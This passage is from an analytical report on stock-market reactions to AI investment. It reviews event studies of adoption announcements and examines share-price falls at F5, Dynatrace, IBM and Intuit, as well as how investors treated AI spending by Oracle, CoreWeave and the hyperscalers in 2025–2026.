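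Forecast revisions are also an imperfect measure of what investors learned about profits. Analysts may revise late, or may have changed their minds before the report without updating their published forecasts. Such random errors make b too small, so the remainder includes some of the reaction to profit news.

### Adoption announcements in Europe

*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) is the largest study of adopters. It covers 526 announcements between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies. The average abnormal return was −0.176% over three days, which was statistically significant but small. For a company worth €20 billion, that is a loss of about €35 million.

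The reaction was less negative when a company named a specific AI technology, worked with an AI specialist or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT. References to European regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, made no significant difference.

Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London exchange. The average abnormal return on the announcement day was +0.114%, indistinguishable from zero. Early adopters and companies with high credit ratings had significantly negative returns, which Kurter and Bhatti took as tentative evidence that companies can benefit from letting others adopt AI first.

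The two European averages have opposite signs, but chance could explain the difference. If abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2%, the British average would have a standard error of 0.17 percentage points and would be consistent with a true effect from about −0.2% to +0.45%. The STOXX Europe 600 also includes large British companies, so some announcements may appear in both studies.

### Adoption announcements in the United States

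Lui, Lee and Ngai (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value*, reported a much larger loss. Across 119 announcements by 62 US-listed companies, shares fell by an average of 1.77% on the day. Losses were greater for companies outside manufacturing and for those with weak information technology or low credit ratings.

The size of this effect is doubtful. If a company worth $20 billion spent $50 million on AI and wasted all of it, its shares should fall by 0.25%. A 1.77% fall would erase $354 million of market value, about seven times the cost of the project. Investors could infer wider problems from the announcement, but they would have to do so very often to produce an average loss this large.

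The returns on neighbouring days are even harder to explain. Viitaniemi (2026), in *High expectations, abnormal returns*, a review of this research, gives the averages for each day:

| Day | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Day before the announcement | −1.66% |
| Day of the announcement | −1.77% |
| Day after | −1.51% |
| All three days | −4.94% |

Viitaniemi suggested that these companies' shares may have been performing poorly in general, but that can't have lasted long, because a loss of 1.6% a day would cut a company's value by about 98% in a year. Alternatively, the expected returns may have been too high, which would make every day look bad. The announcement day was only about 0.2 percentage points worse than the average of the days on either side, which is close to the European result.

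An earlier conference version by Lui and colleagues analysed 67 announcements by 42 companies and reported the same 1.77% fall. If the later sample includes those 67, the 52 new announcements must also have averaged a fall of almost exactly 1.77%. Such a close match would be very unlikely in data this variable, which is another reason not to rely on the figure.

Pietrzak (2025), in *A trillion dollars race*, found positive returns when US-listed companies mentioned ChatGPT in regulatory filings. The sample contained 142 announcements from January to May 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and Viitaniemi gives these average returns by industry:

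| Industry | 3 days | 7 days | 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +1.8% | +2.4% | +2.7% |
| Finance | +0.2% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| Energy and industrial | −0.1% | 0.0% | +0.1% |

Technology shares may have been rising that spring for other reasons, and comparing them with the whole S&P 500 would not remove all of that rise. The eight extra days in the longest window added 0.9 points, or about 0.11 points a day. If the shares would have risen at that rate anyway, a three-day gain of about 1.5% remains, so a general rise probably explains only a small part of the original gain. However, a company may mention ChatGPT because it sells software that uses it, and investors may then expect new revenue as well as lower costs. The gain is therefore weaker evidence about an ordinary company that buys AI tools for its staff.

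### Adoption announcements in China and Indonesia

The largest average gains come from China. *Impact of AI Adoption Announcements on Stock Returns in the Chinese Market* (Chen, 2026), an honours thesis at NYU Shanghai, examined 104 announcements from February to August 2025. Chen used two language models and a manual check to select companies that were actually adopting AI. Chen excluded announcements that covered only computing infrastructure with no concrete use for it, and any made within seven days of a company's financial report.

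Chen calculated expected returns with two models. The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) uses only a share's beta, the market's return and the interest rate on safe assets. The Fama–French model also accounts for the recent performance of small companies and of companies with low market-to-book ratios.

| Benchmark | Window | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPM | 6 days | +5.6% | +0.8% |
| Fama–French | 6 days | +4.4% | +0.5% |
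| CAPM | 21 days | +4.1% | +1.8% |
| Fama–French | 21 days | +2.3% | +0.8% |

The median company gained less than 1% over six days, so the averages depend heavily on a minority of companies with very large gains. A quarter of the companies lost at least 2.5%. An investor who bought shares in a randomly chosen company after such an announcement would have had little reason to expect a 5% gain.

Companies whose AI products could bring in revenue gained more. Companies that developed AI internally also gained at first, but the advantage did not last.

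*Pengaruh Pengumuman Investasi Artificial Intelligence Terhadap Nilai Pasar Perusahaan* (Cahyadhi, 2026), a thesis at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, found no significant average reaction to 107 AI investment announcements from 2019 to 2025. Negative reactions outnumbered positive ones in a medium-length event window. Investors responded better to AI for internal work than to AI for customers. They also responded better to companies in industries that already relied heavily on digital technology.

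### Which differences could come from method alone?

| Study | Announcements | Period | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builders** | | | | |
| *AI capex guidance and stock returns* | At most 140, US | 2019–2025 | 2 days | Higher after cuts; no robust effect of increases |
| **Adopters** | | | | |
| Keil and colleagues | 526, Europe | 2015–2024 | 3 days | −0.18% |
| Kurter and Bhatti | 138, UK | 2019–2023 | 1 day | +0.11%, not significant |
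| Lui and colleagues | 119, US | 2015–2019 | 1 day | −1.77% |
| Pietrzak | 142, US | Jan–May 2023 | 3 days | −0.1% to +1.8%, depending on industry |
| Chen | 104, China | Feb–Aug 2025 | 6 days | +4.4% to +5.6% |
| Cahyadhi | 107, Indonesia | 2019–2025 | Several | Not significant |

The choice of benchmark affects results over longer windows. When Chen switched from CAPM to the Fama–French model, the average 21-day gain for the same companies and announcements fell from 4.1% to 2.3% and was no longer statistically significant. The six-day gain remained significant after the switch, but the test assumes the announcements were independent. There were 104 in about seven months, so many of the windows overlapped, and news about Chinese AI could have moved several of the shares at once.

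If Lui and colleagues overestimated expected returns, that could also explain most of the gap between their results and those of the European studies. Method is less likely to explain why Pietrzak found gains for technology companies but not for banks or energy companies, since Pietrzak used the same method for all of them.

Studies of later years tend to find better returns, which may reflect a real change in investors' attitudes. Keil and colleagues provide the best evidence for such a change, because they used the same method to compare announcements before and after ChatGPT's release. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence, because the country, the industries and the source of the announcements usually differ too.

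Results for particular types of company deserve caution. Low credit ratings went with worse returns in the US study, but companies with high ratings did badly in the British study. Laviola, Renzi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence investment announcements and stock prices*, found positive, negative or insignificant returns depending on the purpose of the investment and whom it affected. A researcher who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if none of the characteristics tested is related to returns.

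### Company size

Two of the studies suggest that investors react less favorably to announcements by larger companies. Kurter and Bhatti found lower returns for larger companies, even though every company in their sample was large enough for the FTSE 100, and Chen found larger gains for smaller companies. Cahyadhi found no significant difference by size. Shenoy and Vafeas had also found that larger US companies gained less from announcing ordinary capital spending.

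Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A $10 million AI project with an NPV of $5 million adds 5% to the value of a $100 million company but only 0.05% to that of a $10 billion company. This would bring large companies' stock reactions close to zero, but not below it. A negative reaction would need another cause, such as more waste at large companies or higher expectations before the announcement.

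The hyperscalers are far larger than almost all of these adopters, but their AI budgets are also far larger relative to their market value. Amazon's $200 billion plan for 2026 equaled about 8% of its market value at the time. A pattern that arises mainly because projects are too small to matter at large companies may therefore not apply to Amazon.

### Effects that take longer to appear

A short event window can miss benefits that investors recognise only gradually. In *Analyzing the market’s reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues examined annual reports from 2005 to 2018 by companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, and classified each mention of AI as actionable, speculative or irrelevant. About 60% of the mentions were actionable, meaning the company described concrete plans to use AI.

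One study measured changes in Tobin's q over the years after disclosure, rather than announcement-day returns. A company's q rose significantly after it first disclosed concrete AI plans, but not after vague or irrelevant mentions of AI. Companies that disclosed no concrete plans while their competitors did lost value in relative terms.

Kanzian and Klotzke (2026), in *How Do AI Focus and Management Stance Influence the Valuation*, found that S&P 500 companies that devoted more of their annual reports to AI had higher long-term valuations, but the tone of what they wrote about AI produced no short-term abnormal returns.

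These results don't contradict a small loss on the announcement day, because investors may wait to see whether a plan works. But a rise in q is weaker evidence that shareholders gained than a rise in the share price. The companies that Basnet and colleagues studied also increased their research spending after disclosing AI plans, and book value leaves out most research. If a company spends $1 billion of cash on research that investors value at $1 billion, its market value stays the same but its book value falls, so a q that uses book value rises even though shareholders have gained nothing.

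## What happens when AI spending comes with weaker guidance?

A company that spends heavily on AI can lose far more value by lowering its forecasts than by raising its budget. In the second half of 2026, shares in IBM, Intuit, F5 and Dynatrace each fell 12% to 25% within a day, and journalists linked all four falls to AI. Of the four companies, only F5 and Dynatrace disappointed investors partly because of their own AI spending, and neither had announced an AI infrastructure budget.

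### Why a forecast can matter more than a budget

A budget covers one year, but investors often assume that a lower forecast of margins or growth applies to every later year too. For example, investors might value a company with $10 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit at 25 times its profit, or $50 billion. If the company wastes an extra $1 billion on a data centre, its shares should fall by 2%. If it instead lowers its margin forecast from 20% to 18%, next year's profit falls by only $200 million. But if investors expect the lower margin to last, the company loses a tenth of its value, or $5 billion. Investors may have similarly extrapolated from one year to several in October, when Meta gave no budget for 2027.

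Growth forecasts matter most for highly valued shares. If investors expect a company's cash to grow at a constant rate for ever, then:

*value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)*

The table uses a discount rate of 10%.

| Expected growth | Value per $1 of next year's cash | If growth is 1 point lower | If growth is 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | $25.00 | $20.00 (−20%) | $33.33 (+33%) |
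| 2% a year | $12.50 | $11.11 (−11%) | $14.29 (+14%) |

The same disappointment lowers the fast-growing company's share price by almost twice as much. But under this formula, good news should raise its shares more than bad news of the same size lowers them. High valuations therefore explain why these shares move so much, but not why they would fall further than they rise.

### Research on disappointed investors

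Skinner and Sloan (2002), in *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, found that imbalance among growth stocks, whose high prices depend on investors expecting profits to grow quickly. These companies were at least as likely to miss profit forecasts as to beat them, and their shares fell disproportionately when they missed. After accounting for these falls, Skinner and Sloan found no other sign that growth stocks did worse than cheaper shares. They concluded that investors had expected too much of growth companies, much as Titman and colleagues concluded about heavy spenders.

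A small imbalance between gains and losses is enough to produce poor returns. If a share beats the market by 4% after a good quarter and falls behind it by 6% after a bad one, and the two are equally common, it trails the market by an average of about 1% a quarter, or 4% a year.

Limits on short-selling could produce the same pattern. A short-seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. *Short-Sales Constraints, Investor Disagreement, and the Asymmetric Market Reaction to Earnings News*, by Mashruwala, Mashruwala and Sarath, tests whether shares fall harder on bad news when short-selling is difficult and investors disagree about a company's value. If optimists think a share is worth $110 and pessimists think $90, but the pessimists can't sell short, the price stays near $110. Results that bring the two sides closer together might then remove $5 of that optimism,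 whatever the news. Good news worth $8 would raise the price by only $3, while equally bad news would lower it by $13. This probably matters less for IBM or F5, since investors can usually borrow shares in large US companies easily.

Researchers disagree about whether narrowly missing a forecast brings an extra penalty. The extra penalty may be small or absent, even among growth stocks, once researchers account for the size of the miss and other differences between companies.

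F5 and Dynatrace had beaten profit forecasts for the quarter, but investors also look at other figures. *Revenue Surprises and Stock Returns* found that share prices on results days respond to revenue surprises as well as profit surprises. *Beyond the street EPS surprise* (Bilinski, 2024) found that surprises in figures other than earnings per share were particularly useful to investors in growth stocks.

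Lowering forecasts early to beat them later doesn't seem to help either. According to Daily Speculations, an investment website, Dan Bernhardt and Murillo Campello concluded in a 2002 draft that shares lose more when analysts lower their forecasts than they regain when the company beats them. Downing and Sharpe (2003) also found no benefit to shareholders from the timing of earnings news, and found that companies' attempts to engineer good surprises often backfired.

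### F5 and Dynatrace: spending that lowers margins

Shares in F5, which sells software and equipment for securing applications, fell about 20% on 28 October 2026, the day after the company published its results. F5 planned to double its number of AI security sales specialists and more than double its AI security marketing, according to *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026). Salespeople and advertising are running costs, unlike data centres, so their full cost reduces profit immediately. AI spending at a company like F5 can therefore lower its profit forecast sooner than a hyperscaler's spending on construction does.

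F5's profit forecast for the next quarter was slightly below analysts' estimates. But for the financial year to September 2027, it forecast adjusted profit of $18.00–18.30 a share, in line with estimates, according to FinancialContent's *Why F5 (FFIV) stock is falling today* (2026). It also expected revenue growth to slow from 11% to 8–9%. That was still faster than the 6.3% that analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to FinancialContent's *F5 (NASDAQ:FFIV) beats Q3 CY2026 sales expectations but stock drops* (2026). F5 therefore forecast more revenue than analysts expected but no more profit, which suggests that margins were the main disappointment.

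A rough calculation shows how much of the fall the lower margins could explain. The quarterly figures from F5 add up to adjusted profit of $17.50 a share for fiscal 2026. If profit had grown in line with revenue:

*profit per share in 2027 = $17.50 × 1.085 = $18.99*

*shortfall = $18.99 − $18.15 = $0.84*

*value of the shortfall at 25 times profit = $21 a share*

F5's share price fell by about $88. Even if AI selling costs caused the entire shortfall and investors expected it to last, those costs would directly explain only about a quarter of the fall. Higher memory prices may also have caused some of the shortfall. F5 had lowered its forecast of gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, in July because of those prices, according to *Story Stocks*.

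Most of the fall came from a lower valuation. F5's shares had risen about 76% since the start of the year, taking them from roughly 17 times the company's own profit forecast to 25 times the new one. After the fall, they traded at about 20 times that new forecast. In the growth formula above, a one-point drop in expected long-run growth would lower the valuation by that much. The AI spending, the slower revenue growth or both could have lowered investors' expectations that far.

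In October 2025, F5 forecast profit 7.7% below analysts' estimates, according to StockStory's *FFIV Q3 Deep Dive* (2025), and its shares fell 7.9%, according to Barchart's *Is F5 Stock Underperforming the Nasdaq*. SiliconANGLE's *F5 shares slide after upbeat quarter overshadowed by breach-related headwinds* (2025) reported that the cause was a security breach. A year later, F5's full-year profit forecast was in line with estimates, but its shares fell more than twice as much. That fits the idea that highly valued shares have further to fall.

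Investors also had reason to think the new forecast was cautious, because F5 had originally forecast revenue growth of 0–4% for fiscal 2026 and growth was 11%. Investors sold anyway, even though the board had approved another $1.5 billion of share buybacks. The shares closed at $321 on 18 November, according to Earnings Feed's *FFIV* (2026). That was still about 12% below their price on the afternoon of the fall, although technology shares had also been weak.

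The timing of the fall offers some support for Bishop's emphasis on AI spending. The shares were down only 5.1% immediately after F5 published its results, which included the profit forecast. Most of the fall came later, after investors had time to study the details and hear from managers. The managers' plans for AI sales may have mattered more than the profit forecast, though evening prices are often a poor guide to the next day's.

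Dynatrace, whose software monitors other companies' applications, is a clearer case of AI spending reducing profit. On 3 November 2026 it raised its revenue forecast for the year but cut its profit and free cash flow forecasts. Its shares fell 14.9% that morning, according to International Business Times' *Dynatrace Stock Tumbles 15% as Profit Outlook Cut Overshadows Strong Second Quarter* (2026). Analysts attributed part of the weaker profit outlook to Dynatrace's October purchase of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems.

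The higher revenue forecast is weaker evidence of demand than it appears, because some of the extra revenue may come from Arize's existing customers. Dynatrace's revenue forecast for the next quarter was 0.2% below analysts' estimates, and its profit forecast also fell short, so investors may have worried about the older business too. They also had to judge whether Dynatrace had paid too much for Arize, which is a different question from whether a new data centre will attract customers.

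Dynatrace also expanded its buybacks, by $1 billion, so both companies were returning cash to shareholders. If investors had mainly feared that managers would waste spare cash, the buybacks should have reassured them. Lower expected profits explain the falls in share price more directly.

### IBM: customers spend their money elsewhere

IBM's shares fell 25% on 14 July 2026 after it announced that quarterly revenue had risen just 1%, to $17.2 billion. Building AI infrastructure worldwide had made servers, memory chips and storage scarce. In late June, many large customers rushed to buy such hardware before an expected price rise, according to The Straits Times' *IBM shares plunge 25% as customers shift spending to AI* (2026). They therefore spent less on IBM's mainframes, the powerful computers that banks use to process transactions, and on the software that runs on them.

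IBM received some of the redirected money. Its sales of storage and non-mainframe servers rose 37%, but revenue at the division that includes mainframes, which earn higher margins, still fell 7%. IBM also said worries about cybersecurity had distracted customers after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks.

A delay in mainframe orders would not justify a 25% fall. If a share costs 25 times the company's yearly profit, a quarter's profit is worth only 1% of the price. Investors must have expected longer-lasting damage. Mark Zhang, an analyst at Citigroup, thought the results would prolong fears of IBM as an "AI-loser". Those fears had grown after a report that Starbucks might replace some of its IBM software. Kirk Materne of Evercore ISI was less worried and attributed the shortfall largely to mainframes. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, partly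 blamed the company for not adapting quickly enough.

AI spending by other companies therefore had a lot to do with IBM's fall. Jamie Friedman of Susquehanna suggested watching Accenture and Cognizant, which sell consulting and technology services, for a similar shift in customers' budgets. If Accenture's shares fell for that reason, the drop would resemble IBM's, although investors might also fear that AI could do some of its consultants' work.

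### Intuit: investors fear that AI will replace the product

Intuit sells the tax software TurboTax and the accounting software QuickBooks. It beat forecasts for the fifth quarter in a row, but its shares were down as much as 12% early on 26 August 2026 (Moadel, 2026, *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks*). Intuit had forecast revenue growth of 9–10% for the next financial year, down from 14% in the year just ended, and expected TurboTax unit sales to grow by only 2–3%.

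Moadel wrote that investors treated this as the first measurable evidence that AI agents could take over work people do with Intuit's software. Adobe and ServiceNow each fell 3%, while a fund of large technology companies lost only 0.3%, which fits a worry about software in particular. However, analysts blamed the slow TurboTax growth on cheaper alternatives, and some customers could have moved to an ordinary low-cost rival.

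Intuit's managers described the coming year as a year of investment, which makes Intuit's case look more like F5's. But they planned to spend on reaching more QuickBooks customers and bringing new users to TurboTax. If AI is taking Intuit's customers, the shares could have fallen just as far without any new spending.

The research on growth stocks doesn't fully explain the size of the fall. Intuit's shares had already lost 46% that year, so investors were much less optimistic even before the forecast. Shares that have already fallen can still drop sharply if investors begin to doubt that customers will need the product at all.

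### Sorting the falls by cause

| Company | Fall | Disappointing news | Whose AI spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | About 20% | Lower margins and slower growth | Its own, on sales and marketing |
| Dynatrace | 15% | Lower profit and cash forecasts | Its own, on buying Arize |
| IBM | 25% | Weak mainframe and software sales | Its customers' |
| Intuit | 12% | Slower growth forecast | Nobody's; investors feared competition from AI |
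| Intel | ? | ? | ? |

Intel's shares fell on 30 October 2026, a day of heavy losses across the market. The fall belongs with F5's and Dynatrace's only if the cost of Intel's own AI spending disappointed investors. Intel could also have disappointed them by losing sales to other AI chip makers, or by failing to make enough chips to meet strong demand. We can't tell which of these was the cause from the fall in its share price, so Intel is unclassified in the table.

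Shares in the other four companies fell by an average of 18%. Two of the four had not disappointed investors by spending on AI, so a researcher who collected them from headlines about AI could mistake that average for the market's reaction to AI spending. Forecasts separate these cases better than headlines do. When a company's own spending is the problem, its margins usually fall while its revenue forecast holds up, as at Dynatrace. A weak revenue forecast suggests that customers are buying less, but it takes more evidence to tell whether they are spending the money on AI equipment or replacing the product with AI.

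None of these companies provides a strong counterexample, which would be a mid-sized company that lowered its profit forecast to invest in AI and whose shares then held steady or rose. Meta's shares rose 10.4% in January 2026 despite a much larger budget, but Meta is a very large company and had forecast higher operating profit. Journalists have little reason to write about a lower forecast that investors ignored, so cases drawn from news of large falls can't show how often investors accept lower profits in return for AI spending.

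## Why do investors give some companies more time than others?

Borrowing explains part of the difference. Since late 2025, shareholders have had little patience with companies that rely on lenders to pay for data centres. The clearest cases are Oracle and CoreWeave, a younger company that rents out AI computing capacity. The pattern is much less regular among the four hyperscalers. Cash flow, signed orders, funding and voting control each fail to explain at least one large move in their share prices.

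### Measuring patience

Investors are patient with a company if its shares fall less than another's, or not at all, after the same amount of unexpected spending relative to market value. One way to compare companies is to work out how much value shareholders gained or lost for each unexpected dollar:

*change in value per dollar = abnormal return × market value ÷ unexpected spending*

Under the NPV rule, a company that wasted all of the unexpected money would score −$1. A score below −$1 means investors inferred something worse than one year of waste.

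| Announcement | Unexpected spending | Share of market value | Return minus the S&P 500's | Change in value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, December 2025 | $15bn | 2.3% | −11.0% | −$4.70 |
| Meta, January 2026 | About $15bn | 0.9% | +10.5% | +$12 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | $60–65bn | 1.6% | +0.7% | +$0.40 |
| Amazon, February 2026 | About $53bn | 2.2% | −7.6% | −$3.40 |

Oracle's $15 billion is the increase over its own earlier forecast. If analysts had already expected some of that increase, the loss per unexpected dollar was even larger. Amazon and Oracle surprised investors by about the same amount relative to their size, but Oracle's shares fell further.

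The measure does not separate the effect of capex from that of other news. Meta gained $12 in market value for each extra dollar of capex, but its strong revenue forecast that evening probably explains most of the gain. The measure is also unreliable when the surprise is close to zero, as it was for Meta and Alphabet in October 2026.

### Seven companies compared

Figures marked † and Oracle's unsourced 2025 figures come from general knowledge of the public record. Readers should check them against company filings. A question mark means the information could not be established.

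| Company | Market value | Capex ÷ operating cash flow | Free cash flow, latest quarter | Cash, end of 2025 | Debt, end of 2025 | Contracted orders | Latest reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.6tn (Jan 2026)† | Under 100% | Positive | $89bn† | $40bn† | $625bn (Dec 2025) | Slightly lower |
| Amazon | $2.4tn (Feb 2026) | Over 100% | Negative | $123bn† | $66bn† | $244bn (Dec 2025)† | −1.4% |
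| Alphabet | $3.5tn (Oct 2026) | 122% | −$9.1bn | $127bn† | $47bn† | $240bn (Dec 2025) | −12.6% |
| Meta | $1.6tn (Oct 2026) | Over 100% | Negative | $82bn† | $59bn† | Uses its capacity itself | −7% |
| Oracle | $0.6tn (June 2026) | 123% | −$5.4bn | $20bn† | $108bn† | $664bn (Aug 2026) | About +4%, evening only |
| CoreWeave | ? | ? | ? | ? | About $50bn (Oct 2026) | $132.5bn (Sept 2026) | Over +5%, evening only |
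| SpaceX | ? | Over 100% | Negative | ? | ? | ? | Fell to a new low |

At the end of 2025 all four hyperscalers held more cash than debt, while Oracle's debt was more than five times its cash. The hyperscalers have borrowed heavily since then, so the debt column understates what they owe now.

### Cash flow

A company that brings in more cash than it spends can wait for its data centres to pay off without raising outside money. Of the five biggest spenders, only Microsoft brought in more than it spent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Melissa Otto of S&P Global argued in Axios' *AI's bottomless pit problem* that investors were "not rewarding negative free cash flow".

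Microsoft's operating cash flow would only narrowly cover its planned capex. Its operations generated almost $183 billion in the year to June 2026, and the $170 billion of capex it plans for calendar 2026 would take 93% of that. Microsoft may have more room than this suggests, because its operating cash flow may keep growing and the $170 billion may include leased equipment that it pays for gradually.

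For companies that spend more than they bring in, cash reserves set a rough limit on how long they can continue without outside money:

*quarters of cash = cash held ÷ quarterly shortfall*

Alphabet's cash at the end of 2025 could cover its latest quarterly shortfall of $9.1 billion for about 14 quarters, while Oracle could cover its own shortfall for about four. Yet Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in October 2026, while Oracle's rose on the evening of its September report. This is the opposite of what we would expect if investors gave companies more time because of their cash reserves.

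Two other cases don't fit. Amazon had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, but its shares did slightly better than the market after its October report. Microsoft had positive free cash flow in January 2026, but its shares fell 10%.

Jensen's free cash flow hypothesis suggests that investors are less patient with a company that has spare cash, because its managers may waste it.

### Outside customers

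A signed order gives investors an outside check on a manager's optimism, because a customer has promised to pay for the computing. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle and CoreWeave all have such orders. Meta uses its capacity for its own products, so investors must look for the benefit in its advertising revenue. Axios reported that strong cloud results and large order backlogs had helped shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet recover from worries about spending, while Meta's shares were almost $200 below their peak.

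But Meta's shares rose more than 10% in both July 2025 and January 2026 without any such orders. Both times the company forecast much more revenue than analysts expected. Investors seem to rely on Meta's revenue forecast the way they rely on a cloud company's order book. That would help explain why Meta's shares move so far in both directions, because a forecast for one quarter can change much faster than contracts that last for years.

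Alphabet's orders did not reassure investors in October 2026 either. Its cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but investors were worried about search, where customers don't sign long contracts.

Orders are also worth less if the customer may be unable to pay, which is why OpenAI's large share of Microsoft's backlog has raised doubts. Some suppliers even fund their own customers. *Magnificent Seven Will Become Low-Profit Tech Utilities, Analyst Warns* (Cingari, 2025) quoted Kai Wu, the founder of Sparkline, who pointed out that Nvidia had invested $100 billion in OpenAI, which could use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that such circular financing made the underlying demand hard to gauge.

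### Oracle

Oracle sells databases and business software and rents out cloud computing. It has more contracted orders than any other company in the table. Its shareholders went from enthusiasm to alarm, and have since regained some of their enthusiasm. The table covers four of its five quarterly reports between September 2025 and September 2026. Oracle's financial year ends in May.

| Report | Contracted orders | Capex plan for the financial year | Share price |
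|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | $455bn | About $25bn → $35bn | +36% the next day |
| 10 December 2025 | $523bn | $35bn → $50bn | −10.8% the next day |
| 10 June 2026 | $638bn | Up to $95bn for the new year | −7.2% before the market opened |
| 10 September 2026 | $664bn | $90–95bn | Up almost 8%, then 4%, that evening |

Oracle reported in September 2025 that its orders had more than tripled in a quarter, from $138 billion to $455 billion. Its shares jumped 36%, even though revenue and profit were slightly below forecasts and it raised its capex plan. Cingari attributed the gain to a data centre deal with OpenAI, and press reports put that deal at about $300 billion.

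Oracle's market value rose by about $244 billion, much more than the new orders could justify. If Oracle eventually kept 20 cents of every dollar of the $317 billion in new orders after all its costs, including the data centres, it would make $63 billion, before discounting for the years it would take to earn. Investors must have assumed that many more orders would follow. Oracle's rise was too large for its orders, much as the later falls in AI shares often look too large for the spending that set them off.

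By December the orders had grown by another $68 billion, but this time the shares fell 10.8%. Revenue was slightly below forecasts again, and the company had raised its capex plan by $15 billion. Investors also had more reason to ask how it would fund the spending, because free cash flow for the quarter was about minus $10 billion.

In February 2026 Oracle said it aimed to raise $50 billion by borrowing and selling shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026). In June it reported that it had spent $55.7 billion in the year just ended, more than its $50 billion spending target. It planned to spend up to $95 billion the following year and to raise almost $40 billion more. Despite strong results, the shares fell 7.2% to $186.70 before the market opened. They had closed at about $242 the day before their 36% jump, so they had lost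 more than that entire gain.

Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell thought Oracle was "more at the mercy of markets" than the hyperscalers because it had not started with a pile of cash. Analysts at JPMorgan were more patient and accepted the borrowing as necessary for faster growth, provided Oracle's cloud business kept growing faster than its larger rivals'.

The September 2026 report is the most useful comparison because Oracle kept roughly the same capex plan but needed less of its own money for it. Managers said on the call that capex after customers' contributions would be at most $70 billion (龙玥, 2026, *甲骨文电话会*). Some customers were paying in advance, and others were supplying their own chips. More than $30 billion of new AI contracts required no extra money from Oracle.

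These advance payments probably already show in Oracle's accounts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives quarterly capex of $28.5 billion and free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion, which implies operating cash flow of about $23.1 billion, more than the quarter's revenue of $19.3 billion. A company's operating cash flow can't normally exceed its revenue unless customers are paying early, and Oracle still has to provide the computing they have paid for.

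The rise that evening fits the funding explanation, but Oracle had also beaten forecasts for revenue and profit and raised its own revenue forecast to at least $90 billion. Managers expected about half of the orders to become revenue within three years, or roughly $110 billion a year. They also said that customers had renewed expiring chip contracts, or new customers had taken over the chips, at prices 20% higher. Most of those chips were at least four years old. If old chips keep earning that much, the data centres are worth more than a five-year life would suggest, though the higher prices may last only as long as chips are scarce.

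### Funding and CoreWeave

CoreWeave depends on lenders even more than Oracle does. It planned capex of $37–39 billion for 2026, almost three times its expected revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest cost it $846 million in the third quarter, or 23% of revenue.

CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on 14 October 2026, although it had announced no new budget. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no single clear cause but pointed to unexpectedly high US inflation, which pushed up interest rates that morning. The fall was the company's worst since February, when its shares slumped after it doubled its capex plan.

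CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, pointed to the company's strong order backlog, but its shares and bonds fell again early the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The shares then recovered to close 5.9% higher, KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses* reported. But they fell again, and by 10 November they had lost more than 40% in a month, even though the company's orders were worth about ten years of its current revenue.

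CoreWeave's shares rose more than 5% that evening after it published its results. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that Intrator said customers' advance payments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply most of the money CoreWeave needed in 2027, and that it would tie new debt to particular contracts. As with Oracle, CoreWeave announced that customers would carry more of the cost at the same time as it raised its revenue forecast, so it is hard to say which one investors welcomed.

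Funding better explains the market's reaction to these two companies than its reaction to the hyperscalers. Microsoft was paying for its own data centres when its shares fell 10%. Meta's new class of shares would let it raise outside money, but Phillips noted that the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities. Selling new shares needn't cost existing shareholders much. If Meta sold $100 billion of shares at the market price, their stake would shrink by about 6%, but the company would have $100 billion more cash. They would lose only if Meta sold the shares too cheaply or spent the money badly.

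### What bond prices add

Shareholders and lenders worry about different things. A lender to Microsoft gets the same interest whether a data centre is brilliant or mediocre, as long as Microsoft can repay. Bond prices can therefore help show whether investors fear waste or default.

| What investors learn | Share price | Bond price |
|---|---|---|
| A rich company will waste money but can easily repay its debts | Falls | Hardly moves |
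| A company is more likely to default | Falls | Falls |
| Interest rates on government bonds have risen | Usually falls | Falls |

CoreWeave's bonds fell along with its shares. Bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A yield is the yearly return a buyer gets if the borrower pays in full, and it rises as the bond's price falls. For a six-year bond, this increase means the price fell by about a fifth.

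Most of that 15% was compensation for the risk of lending to CoreWeave. The US government was paying about 5.3% for ten years at the day's peak, which leaves a gap of almost ten percentage points. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, give a similar figure. Insuring CoreWeave's debt cost more than 10% of the amount insured each year. If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, then:

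*yearly chance of default ≈ 10% ÷ 60% ≈ 17%*

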